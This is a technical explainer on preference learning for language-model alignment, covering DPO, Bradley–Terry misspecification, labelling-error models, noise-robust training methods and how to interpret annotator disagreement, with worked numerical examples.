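DPO is more exposed to infinite scores than RLHF. Suppose that the only label says "Ramaphosa over Zuma". DPO's loss keeps falling as the probability of the Zuma answer approaches zero, whatever the value of τ. In RLHF, a regularized reward model would have given a finite gap, and τ would then have limited the change in the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits this observation to Azar and colleagues, who proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a form of IPO that replaces the logarithmic loss with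 (gap − 1)². The best gap is then 1 if everyone chooses A, and 0.5 if 75% do. In the example, the single label would raise the probability of the Ramaphosa answer from 40% to 64% and no further.

Raheja and Pochhi note that the implicit score is also poorly calibrated for answers that the starting model almost never gives, and undefined for answers whose probability under that model is zero.

### What the data encode without any formula

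The fitting method described so far assumes that scores exist. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the records instead. Its basic object is the conditional preference distribution, which gives, for each prompt and pair of answers, the share of recorded comparisons between the two that the first answer won. In the table of three answers, A beat B in 12 of 15 comparisons, so the share is 80%. This definition doesn't require utilities or noise, and it makes sense even if no person produced the labels.

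Bradley–Terry can represent these shares only if we can give each answer a positive weight, as under Luce's axiom, such that the odds recorded for each pair equal the ratio of the two weights. No such weights exist for this table. The odds are 4 to 1 for A against B and for B against C, so they would have to be 16 to 1 for A against C, but the annotators' odds were 2 to 1.

One way of collecting data guarantees that the condition holds: draw the winner and the loser independently of each other, given the prompt. The score is then

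s(y) = ln(how often y is drawn as a winner / how often y is drawn as a loser)

Developers can arrange this by having a strong model write all the "preferred" answers and a weak model write all the "rejected" ones. If the strong model gives answer A 40% of the time and the weak model gives it 10% of the time, A's score is ln 4, or 1.39. An answer that both models give equally often scores 0. The Bradley–Terry model fits such data perfectly, although no annotator compared any answers. The score measures how much more often the strong model gives an answer than the weak model does, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the scores are anyone's utilities.

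The converse of this guarantee is false, because annotators whose choices follow Bradley–Terry will produce representable data even if someone chose the pairs in a way that makes winners and losers statistically dependent. For such data, Pukdee and colleagues prove only that some independent way of drawing pairs would have given the same shares.

### The closest approximation

When no scores can reproduce the shares, the model is misspecified, meaning that the data don't satisfy its assumptions. Fitting it still returns scores, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, these are the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the true shares. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

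Those weights can change the scores a lot. If the three win rates in the table stay the same (80%, 80% and 67%) but A against C gets ten times as many labels, the predicted rate for A over C falls from 80% to 69%, much closer to the true 67%. The prediction for A over B gets worse, dropping from 67% to 60% when the true rate is 80%. A's score lead over C shrinks from 1.39 to 0.79, although nobody's preferences have changed. If Bradley–Terry had been correct, the extra labels would have made the scores more precise without moving them towards different values.

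DPO can also be misspecified because its implicit scores must come from a policy the network can represent, and no network can represent every policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO also finds a closest approximation weighted by comparison counts, but only among the scores available to the policy. In the paper's example, three answers have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and the data are unlimited. The policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, and it has one adjustable number, which can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's.

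If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises the first answer, because it beats the third. That pushes down the second answer, which is the best of the three. With τ = 1, the policy ends up giving the three answers 67%, 9% and 24% of the time, and its average true score falls from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with the correct scores would have moved the policy the other way. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so the example shows only that this can happen, not how often it does. Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra variables that give the scores more freedom, and report that it agreed better with held-out human preferences on real language models.

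### Scores that converge on the wrong probabilities

Pukdee and colleagues tested their theorem on artificial data, where they knew the true scores. They used 16 items as both prompts and answers, and a small neural network assigned the scores. One dataset followed Bradley–Terry. To the other, they added cycles of three answers in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each a little more often than the formula predicts. The cycles don't change the best-fitting scores, because each answer gains as many wins as it loses and so keeps the same total.

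The table of three answers above is built the same way. It starts with results of 10 to 5, 10 to 5 and 12 to 3, which fit Bradley–Terry exactly, then adds two wins for A over B, two for B over C and two for C over A.

| | Score error, 128 labels | Score error, 131,072 labels | Probability error, 128 labels | Probability error, 131,072 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data that follow Bradley–Terry | 0.242 | 0.098 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
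| Data with added cycles | 0.253 | 0.073 | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The true scores lie between −1 and 1, and the figures are averages over five runs. On both datasets the learned scores moved towards the same target. The final score error was lower on the cyclic data, but the difference is within the variation between runs. The predicted probabilities also improved on both datasets, but on the cyclic data they were still off by 6.6 percentage points after 131,072 labels, and the theory implies that more labels would never remove all of this error.

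If an engineer trained two reward models on separate halves of the cyclic data, their scores would agree closely. This would show that there were enough labels, but the scores could still be wrong if the formula didn't suit the people who gave those labels. Pukdee and colleagues designed the cycles not to affect the scores, so the experiment doesn't indicate how large the errors are in human data.

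### Pairs made by editing

Some datasets contain pairs in which one answer is an edited version of the other and is recorded as the winner. Pukdee and colleagues consider these pairs suspect because the winner depends heavily on the loser.

Editors who improve every draft they receive might add a caveat to a short answer, add sources to the version with the caveat, and cut the version with sources back to the short answer because it has become too long. If every edit is recorded as a win for the edited version, each version wins as often as it loses, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, while in the data the edited version wins 100% of the time.

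Real edits might not form cycles. But if each draft appears only with its own correction, the corrections never lose and the labels don't link one draft to another. The missing comparisons then have to come from the network's features. Dependence between winner and loser is only a warning sign, and Pukdee and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to test for in long texts. Their separate advice on which pairs to collect concerns the size of score gaps and how well the comparisons link the answers.

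### Asking only for the right order

If the predicted probabilities may be wrong, one response is to do without them. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs to identify the better answer, so it only requires what they call order consistency, meaning that a truly better answer always gets a higher score. Squaring or stretching a set of positive scores changes the predicted probabilities but not the order. They therefore assume only that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap between answers is larger. The exact curve relating accuracy to that gap can take any shape that meets these conditions.

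This allows a simpler method, which splits each pair into two separate examples, marks the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. An answer's score is the log-odds the classifier gives to "winner". For the three answers in the table, an ideal classifier would score A at ln(22/8), or 1.01, B at 0, and C at −1.01. The order is the same as under Bradley–Terry, but the gaps are nearly 50% larger.

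With equal numbers of winners and losers, the ideal classifier's score is the same logarithm that Pukdee and colleagues derive for independently drawn pairs, so the two methods agree when winners and losers are independent. They can disagree badly when an answer's chance of winning depends on its opponent, because the classifier is trained on each answer separately. Suppose an excellent answer usually beats a decent one, and a poor answer usually beats a dreadful one. The classifier learns to label the poor answer a winner and the decent answer a loser. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between the two scores in each pair, so these comparisons don't push it towards that mistake.

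### Twelve thousand runs

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 training runs. They used three open language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B), each with and without extra fine-tuning, and two sets of Anthropic prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models, which they call "golden", supplied the labels in place of human annotators. The experimenters varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%.

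They trained a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier with the same kind of network, and a classifier built from decision trees. To test each model, they generated 500 answers to a prompt, picked the answer with the highest learned score, and looked up its golden score.

The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry. They led at every number of labels tested, and their performance fell less as wrong labels became more common, though Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators chose according to a logistic function of the golden score gap, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. So Bradley–Terry was the correct model of these labels but still came second in most settings. This is good evidence that a correct formula doesn't guarantee the best ranking from limited, noisy data. Because the annotators were simulated, the experiment doesn't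 test whether human choices follow the formula.

Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts, and this improved all three methods. The benefit was largest when the two answers to a prompt were of similar quality, and there was less need for such comparisons when they paired the best and worst of ten answers. Comparisons across prompts would also show how the scores for one prompt line up with those for another, which ordinary labels leave undetermined. But a golden reward model already has a common scale for all prompts, which a person choosing between a good poem and a good answer about South Africa may not have.

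### What the order leaves out

Picking the best of 500 answers depends only on the order of their scores, so a method could get the gaps between scores wrong without doing worse on this test. RLHF does use the gaps, weighing them against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model gives three answers equally often and τ = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 lead to a policy that gives them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Scores of 0, 1.9 and 2 have the same order, but the percentages become 7%, 44% and 49%.

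The gaps between scores also affect how fast a policy trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when the answers the policy is likely to give get similar scores. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance of those scores. Shrinking every gap a hundredfold would keep the answers in the same order but raise that minimum time about 22-fold. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, and a much less accurate one can do better in the same time.

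If a reward model shrinks all its scores by the same factor, engineers can fix this by rescaling them. Rescaling doesn't help if the model's scores vary widely across answers that the policy never gives but are nearly the same for the answers it does give. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward model with more variance in its scores could beat training on the true reward.

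Dropping the probabilities also removes a way of catching mistakes. If a model predicts an 80% chance that annotators will choose A over C, that figure can be checked against the 67% of the time they actually chose A. A model that only ranks A above C is consistent with that result, and would be equally consistent with 51%.

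## How labelling errors change the scores

A dataset sometimes records "B over A" when the annotator would have chosen A after careful judgment. The annotator may have skimmed, misread the question or clicked the wrong button. Software can also cause errors. Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months, and that correcting the ratings changed the winner in nearly half of the examples. A label can be wrong only if there is a right one, and there may not be one when people want different things.

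### Four kinds of error

Some errors are equally likely to flip any label, as a slip of the finger might be. Collecting more labels removes the random scatter that these flips cause, but the scores still end up too close together.

Some labelling errors are more likely when two answers are close in quality or hard to compare. If annotators make mistakes only because the answers are almost equally good, the Bradley–Terry formula already accounts for those mistakes, and collecting more labels averages them out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 labels sampled using the formula's probabilities. Although 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels, the scaling trend found without noise persisted, with a slightly looser fit.

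But pairs can be hard to judge for other reasons, such as length. Suppose annotators reverse 5% of their labels on short answers and 35% on long ones. A true 90% preference then appears as 86% between short answers and 62% between long ones. The score gap between the short answers is 3.7 times the gap between the long ones, and more labels won't remove the difference.

Error rates can also differ between annotators. If half the annotators make no mistakes, the other half reverse 40% of their labels, and everyone gets a random selection of pairs, the win rates look as if everyone reversed 20%. Hiring more annotators limits how much any one of them can distort the scores, but collecting more labels from a careless one doesn't. If a careless annotator labels all the medical prompts, the errors distort only the medical scores.

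Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer can reverse the order of two answers. Suppose 45% of annotators prefer a long answer to a short one, and a fifth of the rest choose the long one by mistake because it looks thorough. The long answer then wins 56% of the time, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong ranking more certain. A bias towards the answer on the left is easier to deal with. If an annotator picks the left answer without reading 30% of the time, and the software randomises which answer appears on the left, half of those picks match the annotator's real preference anyway, so the bias becomes a constant flip rate of 15%.

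### What a constant flip rate does

If a share ε of labels is reversed at random, then

observed win rate = (1 − ε) × true win rate + ε × (1 − true win rate)

With ε = 20%, a true rate of 90% becomes 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

| True win rate | Observed with 20% flips | True score gap | Observed score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
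| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite | 1.39 |

If 20% of labels are flipped, the gap between two answers' scores cannot exceed 1.39, the natural logarithm of 80/20, however strong the preference. The favourite in each pair stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, but identifying it takes more data. For two answers of nearly equal quality, a 20% flip rate requires about 2.8 times as many labels for the same confidence about which is better.

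Flipped labels distort how strong preferences appear, and rescaling the scores doesn't fully correct this. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, a policy trained on correct scores with τ = 1 would give the favourite 90% of the time when its true win rate is 90%. With scores fitted to the flipped labels, an engineer could restore that figure by lowering τ to 0.48. But the policy would then give a favourite with a true win rate of 99% only 94% of the time, and one with a true win rate of 60% would appear 62% of the time.

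Flipped labels also stop the data from following Bradley–Terry. In the earlier example with three answers, flipping 20% of the labels changes the win rates from 75%, 75% and 90% to 65%, 65% and 74%. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates would imply a third of 77.5%. The model is therefore misspecified, and its scores depend partly on which pairs annotators compared most.

### The accuracy ceiling

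Even perfect scores can't predict every label, because annotators' choices vary. Slides from Stanford University call the best achievable result Bayes-optimal. If one answer in each pair has a 75% chance of being chosen, a model with perfect scores always predicts that answer and matches 75% of single labels. Two independent labels for the same pair agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), since both must pick the more likely answer or both the less likely one. A good reward model can therefore predict an annotator's choice better than a second annotator can.

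Published agreement rates set upper and lower limits on the ceiling, the best possible accuracy on single labels. If two comparable annotators agree at a rate a, the ceiling is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. It equals the higher figure if all pairs are equally clear, and the lower one if everyone agrees about some pairs and splits evenly on the rest.

Agreement varies widely between tasks. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a set of legal questions with a scoring guide for annotators, reports about 80% from a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. With only about 67 pairs checked, the figure could be off by 10 points. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite older figures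 of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. The lowest rates come from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu gives 63% for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators, and found that 50 online participants matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time.

| Task | Agreement | Implied ceiling for single labels |
|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | About 80% | 80–89% |
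| Summaries | 76% | 76–86% |
| General instructions | 73% | 73–84% |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 71–83% |
| HH-RLHF, researchers and annotators | 63% | 63–75% |
| HH-RLHF, new participants and original labels | 56.1% | 56–67% |

The HH-RLHF rows are rougher than the others, because they compare two different groups of people.

The research-report paper calls its 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Its model reached 65.68%, and the paper concludes that ambiguous pairs account for most of the remaining error. But 71.4% is the lowest value the bound could have. If the pairs were all about equally clear, the bound would be 83% for single labels and 92% for majority votes of three, which would leave the model plenty of room to improve.

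Three labels per pair can't show whether all pairs are equally clear or whether the experts all agree on some pairs and are evenly divided on the rest, because both cases would produce the same share of unanimous votes. A fourth label could distinguish them, because the experts would split two against two on 12% of pairs in the first case and 21% in the second.

The treatment of ties also changes the rates. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged the same 120 pairs and could declare a tie. The researchers dropped the person who agreed least with the others. In 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five, one person declared a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they usually agreed. A dataset that forbids or discards ties therefore can't be compared directly with one that counts them.

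Reward-model accuracies should be interpreted with the same caution. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. The proprietary model predicted the winner 87.5% of the time in mathematics and 73.9% in coding, compared with 70.8% and 57.3% for the public model. Both may have scored higher in mathematics because the maximum achievable accuracy is higher there. But within each subject both models were tested on the same pairs, so that limit can't explain why the public model was about 17 points behind.

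### Experiments with deliberate errors

In 2024 two teams measured the effect of labelling errors by adding them on purpose. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's labels as correct, added errors to them, and trained a smaller language model on the result with DPO. They tried flipping all labels with equal probability, and two kinds of error that were more common when the reward model scored the two responses similarly. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm. Below a 30% error rate, an extra 10 percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting point by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong.

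Stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model didn't help. Dropping pairs with similar scores helped against the errors concentrated on close pairs, even though the best setting discarded more than half the data. This filtering didn't help against uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It also relied on the reward model that had supplied the correct labels, and no such model is available in practice.

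Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public datasets and concluded that reward models keep their accuracy until 30–40% of labels are wrong. This overstates the models' robustness somewhat, since they kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as the flip formula implies. On UltraFeedback, this made them better calibrated, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

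Later experiments also suggest that flipped labels shrink score gaps more than they reduce accuracy. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Under the flip formula, every gap should have halved by the time 25% of labels were flipped, so trained networks don't follow it exactly. After training with 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model still matched more than 61% of the dataset's labels, a higher share than Wu's human participants matched.

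*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similarly gradual decline on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy fell from 84% to 80% when a quarter of the training labels were random, and to 76% when half were. A random label is right about half the time, so roughly 12% and 25% of the labels were flipped. Systematic errors in calibration had little effect.

Wu's results contradict the 2024 finding that the type of error makes no difference. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A likely reason for the disagreement is that Gao and colleagues' annotators labelled the closest pairs almost at random, so right and wrong labels partly cancelled out. Wu reversed all the labels on such pairs, so there were no correct ones to offset the errors.

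Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random, yet the scores the model gave its picks kept rising as the number of answers grew.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If engineers know the flip rate, they can undo its average effect in the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula used in robust DPO (rDPO), a 2024 method:

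corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

With a labelling error rate ε of 20%, each label counts as 4/3 of a label in the recorded direction and −1/3 of a label in the other. If 74 of 100 labels favour A, A's corrected total is 74 × 4/3 − 26 × 1/3 = 90 and B's is 10, which are the true proportions.

The correction is right only on average. If nine of ten labels favour A, the corrected totals are 11.7 and −1.7, and the loss keeps falling as the score gap grows without limit. A safer version puts the flips inside the predicted probability. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice before any flip, the loss is

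−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With ε = 20%, no single label can then add more than 1.61 to the loss, however badly it contradicts the model.

Both versions need a value for ε, and the labels for one pair don't determine it. An observed 74% could come from a true rate of 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 80% with 10% flipped, or 74% with none flipped. Assuming that 25% are flipped would raise the estimated true rate to 98% and the score gap to 3.89. The *Guide* says that 5–20% covers most real annotation, while Gao and colleagues cite 19–37% for crowd workers on one benchmark. At 37%, an observed 74% would imply a true rate above 100%.

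### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption that the error rate is the same for every pair. Their method, FA-DPO, uses the second loss above but estimates a separate ε for each pair. A small logistic model predicts ε from the answers' lengths, how predictable their text is, and the gap between their implicit scores. Training alternates between updating this model and updating the policy. If the estimated ε exceeds 50%, the pair trains the policy to favour the answer labelled worse.

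The method assumes that careful choices follow Bradley–Terry and that the chosen features explain the flips. It also needs a reasonable policy to spot bad labels, but training that policy requires good estimates of which labels are bad. Xu and colleagues therefore first train the flip model for a while, using what the policy has learned early on.

Experimenters tested FA-DPO by reversing labels according to a logistic model of the same general form as its own model of labelling errors. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels reversed, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with FA-DPO ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52% for DPO and 54% for the best alternative. Its win rate against the starting model was 70%, compared with 64% for DPO. Robust DPO, which incorrectly assumed that the error rate was constant, ranked only 48% of pairs correctly. With no added reversals, FA-DPO's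 accuracy was 73% and DPO's was 68%, but both had a win rate of 67%. The large gains therefore come from errors that the experimenters added.

Having only one label per pair limits all such methods. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that even someone who knew the true scores couldn't reliably tell a flipped label from a genuine but unusual choice. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, the best possible guess about whether a label was flipped is wrong 25% of the time when the true preference is 75%, and 10% of the time when it is 90%. Finding every flip among 100,000 labels would require score gaps of around 11.5 or more, equivalent to preferences of at least about 99.999%.

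Their own method, RW-DPO, therefore leaves most labels alone, gives less weight to those that strongly contradict the model, and reverses the most extreme ones. It assumes that most labels are reliable and that an initial DPO fit moves the model in roughly the right direction. With 10–30% of labels flipped, its win rate didn't fall as flips increased, and was higher than that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Undoing the flips could at best have matched DPO on the unflipped labels, so the method must also help in some other way, perhaps by correcting errors already in the original labels.

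### Estimating who is reliable

When several people label the same pairs, how often they agree can help estimate each person's accuracy. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and their errors are independent. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, a majority vote gives B. But the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1, so A is probably right.

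Nobody knows the 90% and 60% in advance. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RGPO that estimates them together with the true labels. RGPO uses its current estimates of annotators' reliability to calculate how probable each true label is, uses those probabilities to re-estimate reliability, and repeats until the estimates settle. For each annotator, it estimates a table of how often they answer A, B or "tie" for each true label, so it can detect habits such as avoiding a decision. It then discards pairs it estimates to be ties and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

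On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, adding RGPO to DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on another from 43.7% to 46.6%. With a Qwen model, the win rate on the second benchmark fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Part of the benefit may come from discarding unclear pairs, since the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%.

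RGPO also produced six annotator reliability scores for the HelpSteer2 dataset, ranging from 0.479 to 0.699. The dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the record as one annotator, and the scores may not describe six actual people. The method also assumes that each pair has one true preference, so someone with unusual but consistent tastes looks unreliable.

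*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates annotators' reliability and the scores in one model. An annotator's probability of choosing A is σ(β × score gap), where β is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for one who clicks at random and −1 for one who always tries to mislead. Reversing the sign of every β and every score would fit the labels equally well, so the formula has to be supplemented with the assumption that most annotators are honest.

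Shejole and colleagues tested their method on questions with known answers, such as which of two photographed people is older. On 250,249 such comparisons, it put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.01% for plain Bradley–Terry. The dataset's makers had already removed workers who failed easy questions, which left little to correct. When the researchers added enough fake annotators to make up 44% of the total, plain Bradley–Terry deteriorated sharply, while their method deteriorated much less.

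### Using a small clean set

Researchers can use a few trustworthy labels to estimate the error rates in a much larger set. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for labels that approve or disapprove of single answers. It estimates separate rates for good answers marked bad (μ) and bad answers marked good (ν), so it can handle data in which one kind of error is more common than the other.

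For each answer, a network first estimates μ, the chance of disapproval if the answer is good, and ν, the chance of approval if it is bad. Each recorded mark r, which is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, then becomes (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). If μ is 30% and ν is 10%, an approval becomes 1.5 and a disapproval becomes −0.17. Good answers get 70% approvals and 30% disapprovals, so their corrected marks average 1, while those of bad answers average 0. The network adjusts its estimates until the corrected marks resemble the clean marks on similar answers. The reward model then trains on a loss corrected with these rates.

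The method requires that μ + ν be below 100% and that the clean set be correct and cover the kinds of answers in the noisy set. Pan and colleagues kept 5% of three datasets clean and corrupted the rest. On HelpSteer, ordinary training had an R² (the share of variation explained) of −0.19, which is worse than giving every answer the average score. CleanRM reached 0.34, compared with 0.29 for the best of 20 alternatives, but only 0.10 when it used a single error rate for all answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, R² rose from 0.65 to 0.80, and a Qwen model trained with the resulting rewards improved its score on a safety benchmark from 0.67 to 0.79.

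The experiments treated each dataset's original ratings as correct, so they measure how well CleanRM recovers those ratings despite simulated errors. Any mistakes in the original ratings would remain. Pan and colleagues leave extending CleanRM to pairs for future work.

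## What a split vote means

Suppose 100 people compare two short poems, one rhyming and one in free verse, and 50 choose each. Nobody misclicks. At least three situations could produce this split. Everyone may waver, choosing one poem today and the other tomorrow. Half the people may always prefer the rhyming poem, while the other half always prefer the free verse. Or nobody may have a preference, and people pick one because the form requires a choice.

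A Bradley–Terry model gives the poems equal scores in all three cases. If everyone wavers, averaging the votes works well, because equal scores describe each person correctly. If people fall into two camps, the scores are wrong for everyone, and a developer could satisfy more people by personalizing the AI's answers. If nobody has a view, the votes contain no information about the poems, and the developer should ask again with a better question or different people.

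| Situation | Vote | Different people disagree | People disagree with themselves | People abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50–50 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a view | 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected labels from 25 people on each pair of answers to open-ended prompts, which have no single right answer, and the labels were often divided. They attribute this to "idiosyncratic" preferences, which assumes that the people who disagreed would stand by their choices, but the data can't confirm that because each person labelled a pair only once.

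### What each kind of label reveals

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which of these situations different kinds of label can tell apart. In their model, a person judging A against B may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference, each with some probability. Call the probability of preferring A minus the probability of preferring B the person's lean. It runs from −1 for someone who always prefers B to 1 for someone who always prefers A. Three quantities then describe the population:

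- **Average direction (d)** is the average lean.
- **Persistent disagreement (V)** is the variance of the leans. It is 0 if everyone leans the same way equally strongly, and 1 if half the people always prefer A and half always prefer B.
- **The share with no strict preference (n)** is the average probability of having none.

Most preference data are anonymous two-way choices, with nothing to show which labels came from the same person. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. The share choosing A is then (1 + d)/2, so the vote determines d. It leaves V and n free to take any values that satisfy

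n ≤ 1 − |d| and V ≤ 1 − n − d²

A 70–30 vote for A, for example, means that d = 0.4. Perhaps everyone chooses A 70% of the time (V = 0, n = 0). Perhaps 70% of people always choose A and 30% always choose B (V = 0.84, n = 0). Or perhaps 40% prefer A, and the other 60% have no view and choose at random, splitting evenly (V = 0.24, n = 0.6). In that last case B gets 30% of the votes although nobody prefers it. Collecting additional anonymous labels would measure the 70% more precisely, but would never show which explanation is right.

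Asking the same people twice reveals persistent disagreement. Someone with lean m gives two different answers with probability (1 − m²)/2, while two people drawn at random disagree with probability (1 − d²)/2. Averaging the first expression over everyone and subtracting it from the second leaves half the variance of the leans, so

V = 2 × (rate at which different people disagree − rate at which people disagree with themselves)

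If people disagree with each other 50% of the time and with themselves 10% of the time, V = 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. The maximum for an even vote is 1, so most of this disagreement is persistent.

Even then, two explanations remain. In the first, 40% of people always choose A, 40% always choose B and 20% have no view. Those 20% contradict themselves half the time, which accounts for the 10%. In the second, everyone belongs to a camp and picks its favourite about 95% of the time. Letting people abstain would distinguish the two explanations, since a fifth of people would abstain under the first and nobody would under the second. Saravanan and colleagues prove that determining all three quantities requires both repeated labels and abstentions.

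An experiment tested this on 360 artificial questions, designed so that the votes looked alike whether the right response was to average, personalize or ask again. With only anonymous labels, 512 per question, the right response was chosen no more often than by chance. Repeats alone couldn't identify the questions on which many people had no view, and abstentions alone couldn't identify those with persistent disagreement. Only repeats and abstentions together distinguished all three cases. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it involved no human annotators.

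With real people, sample size becomes a problem. If 100 people judge the same pair twice and contradict themselves 10% of the time, the margin of error on that rate is about 6 percentage points, which makes V uncertain by about 0.12. Hardly any pair in a training set gets that many labels. But the formula only subtracts one rate from another, so a developer can average both rates over many pairs and estimate the typical persistent disagreement from a few repeat judgments of each pair.

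### What the three quantities leave open

A high V shows that people differ in a stable way, but not necessarily that they have different values. In *Position*, a conference paper on whether labels reflect genuine preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful". One annotator may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both will choose consistently. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, whereas personalization would build the misunderstanding into the product.

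Like a tie, an abstention can have several causes, including an objection to the question itself. Separate buttons for these causes would show how common each one is. The theorem also assumes that abstentions are sincere, but some people with a view might abstain to save effort.

The assumption that people with no view choose as if by flipping a fair coin matters too. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, but 30 of A's votes came from people who had no view and clicked on the longer answer. Among those with a view, B wins by 40 to 30. Randomizing the answers' positions doesn't correct for a preference for length. Saravanan and colleagues show that if forced choices may lean one way by an unknown amount, anonymous labels no longer determine even the average direction of preference, although data that included abstentions still would.

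### What memory does to a repeated answer

The formula for V assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's probabilities. Someone who chooses A 70% of the time must have a 70% chance of choosing it the second time, whatever they chose the first time. Anyone who remembers the first answer and repeats it breaks this assumption.

Memory of earlier answers can account for the whole estimate of V. Suppose everyone wavers evenly between A and B, so the true V is 0. If 80% of people remember their first answer and repeat it, only the other 20% can contradict themselves, and half of them do. The rate of self-disagreement is then 10%, and the formula gives V = 0.8, the same as in the example above, even though this population has no persistent disagreement.

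A mood that lasts through both judgments has a similar effect. Waiting longer reduces both problems but gives people time to change their minds, and the formula then counts a real change of opinion as wavering. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and preferably asking the repeat in a different session. A developer could also try several intervals. If self-disagreement rises steeply between an hour and a week, the answers an hour apart were probably not independent.

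### Opinions that may not exist

Political scientists have argued about unstable answers for sixty years. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when the same Americans answered the same policy questions in successive interviews, their answers on some issues were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and were answering more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same instability in people who do have opinions.

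Their dispute is similar to the one that V = 0.8 does not settle. Converse's account resembles the population in which 80% have firm views and 20% toss coins, and Achen's the one in which everyone has a view but sometimes fails to express it. On either account, people will contradict themselves.

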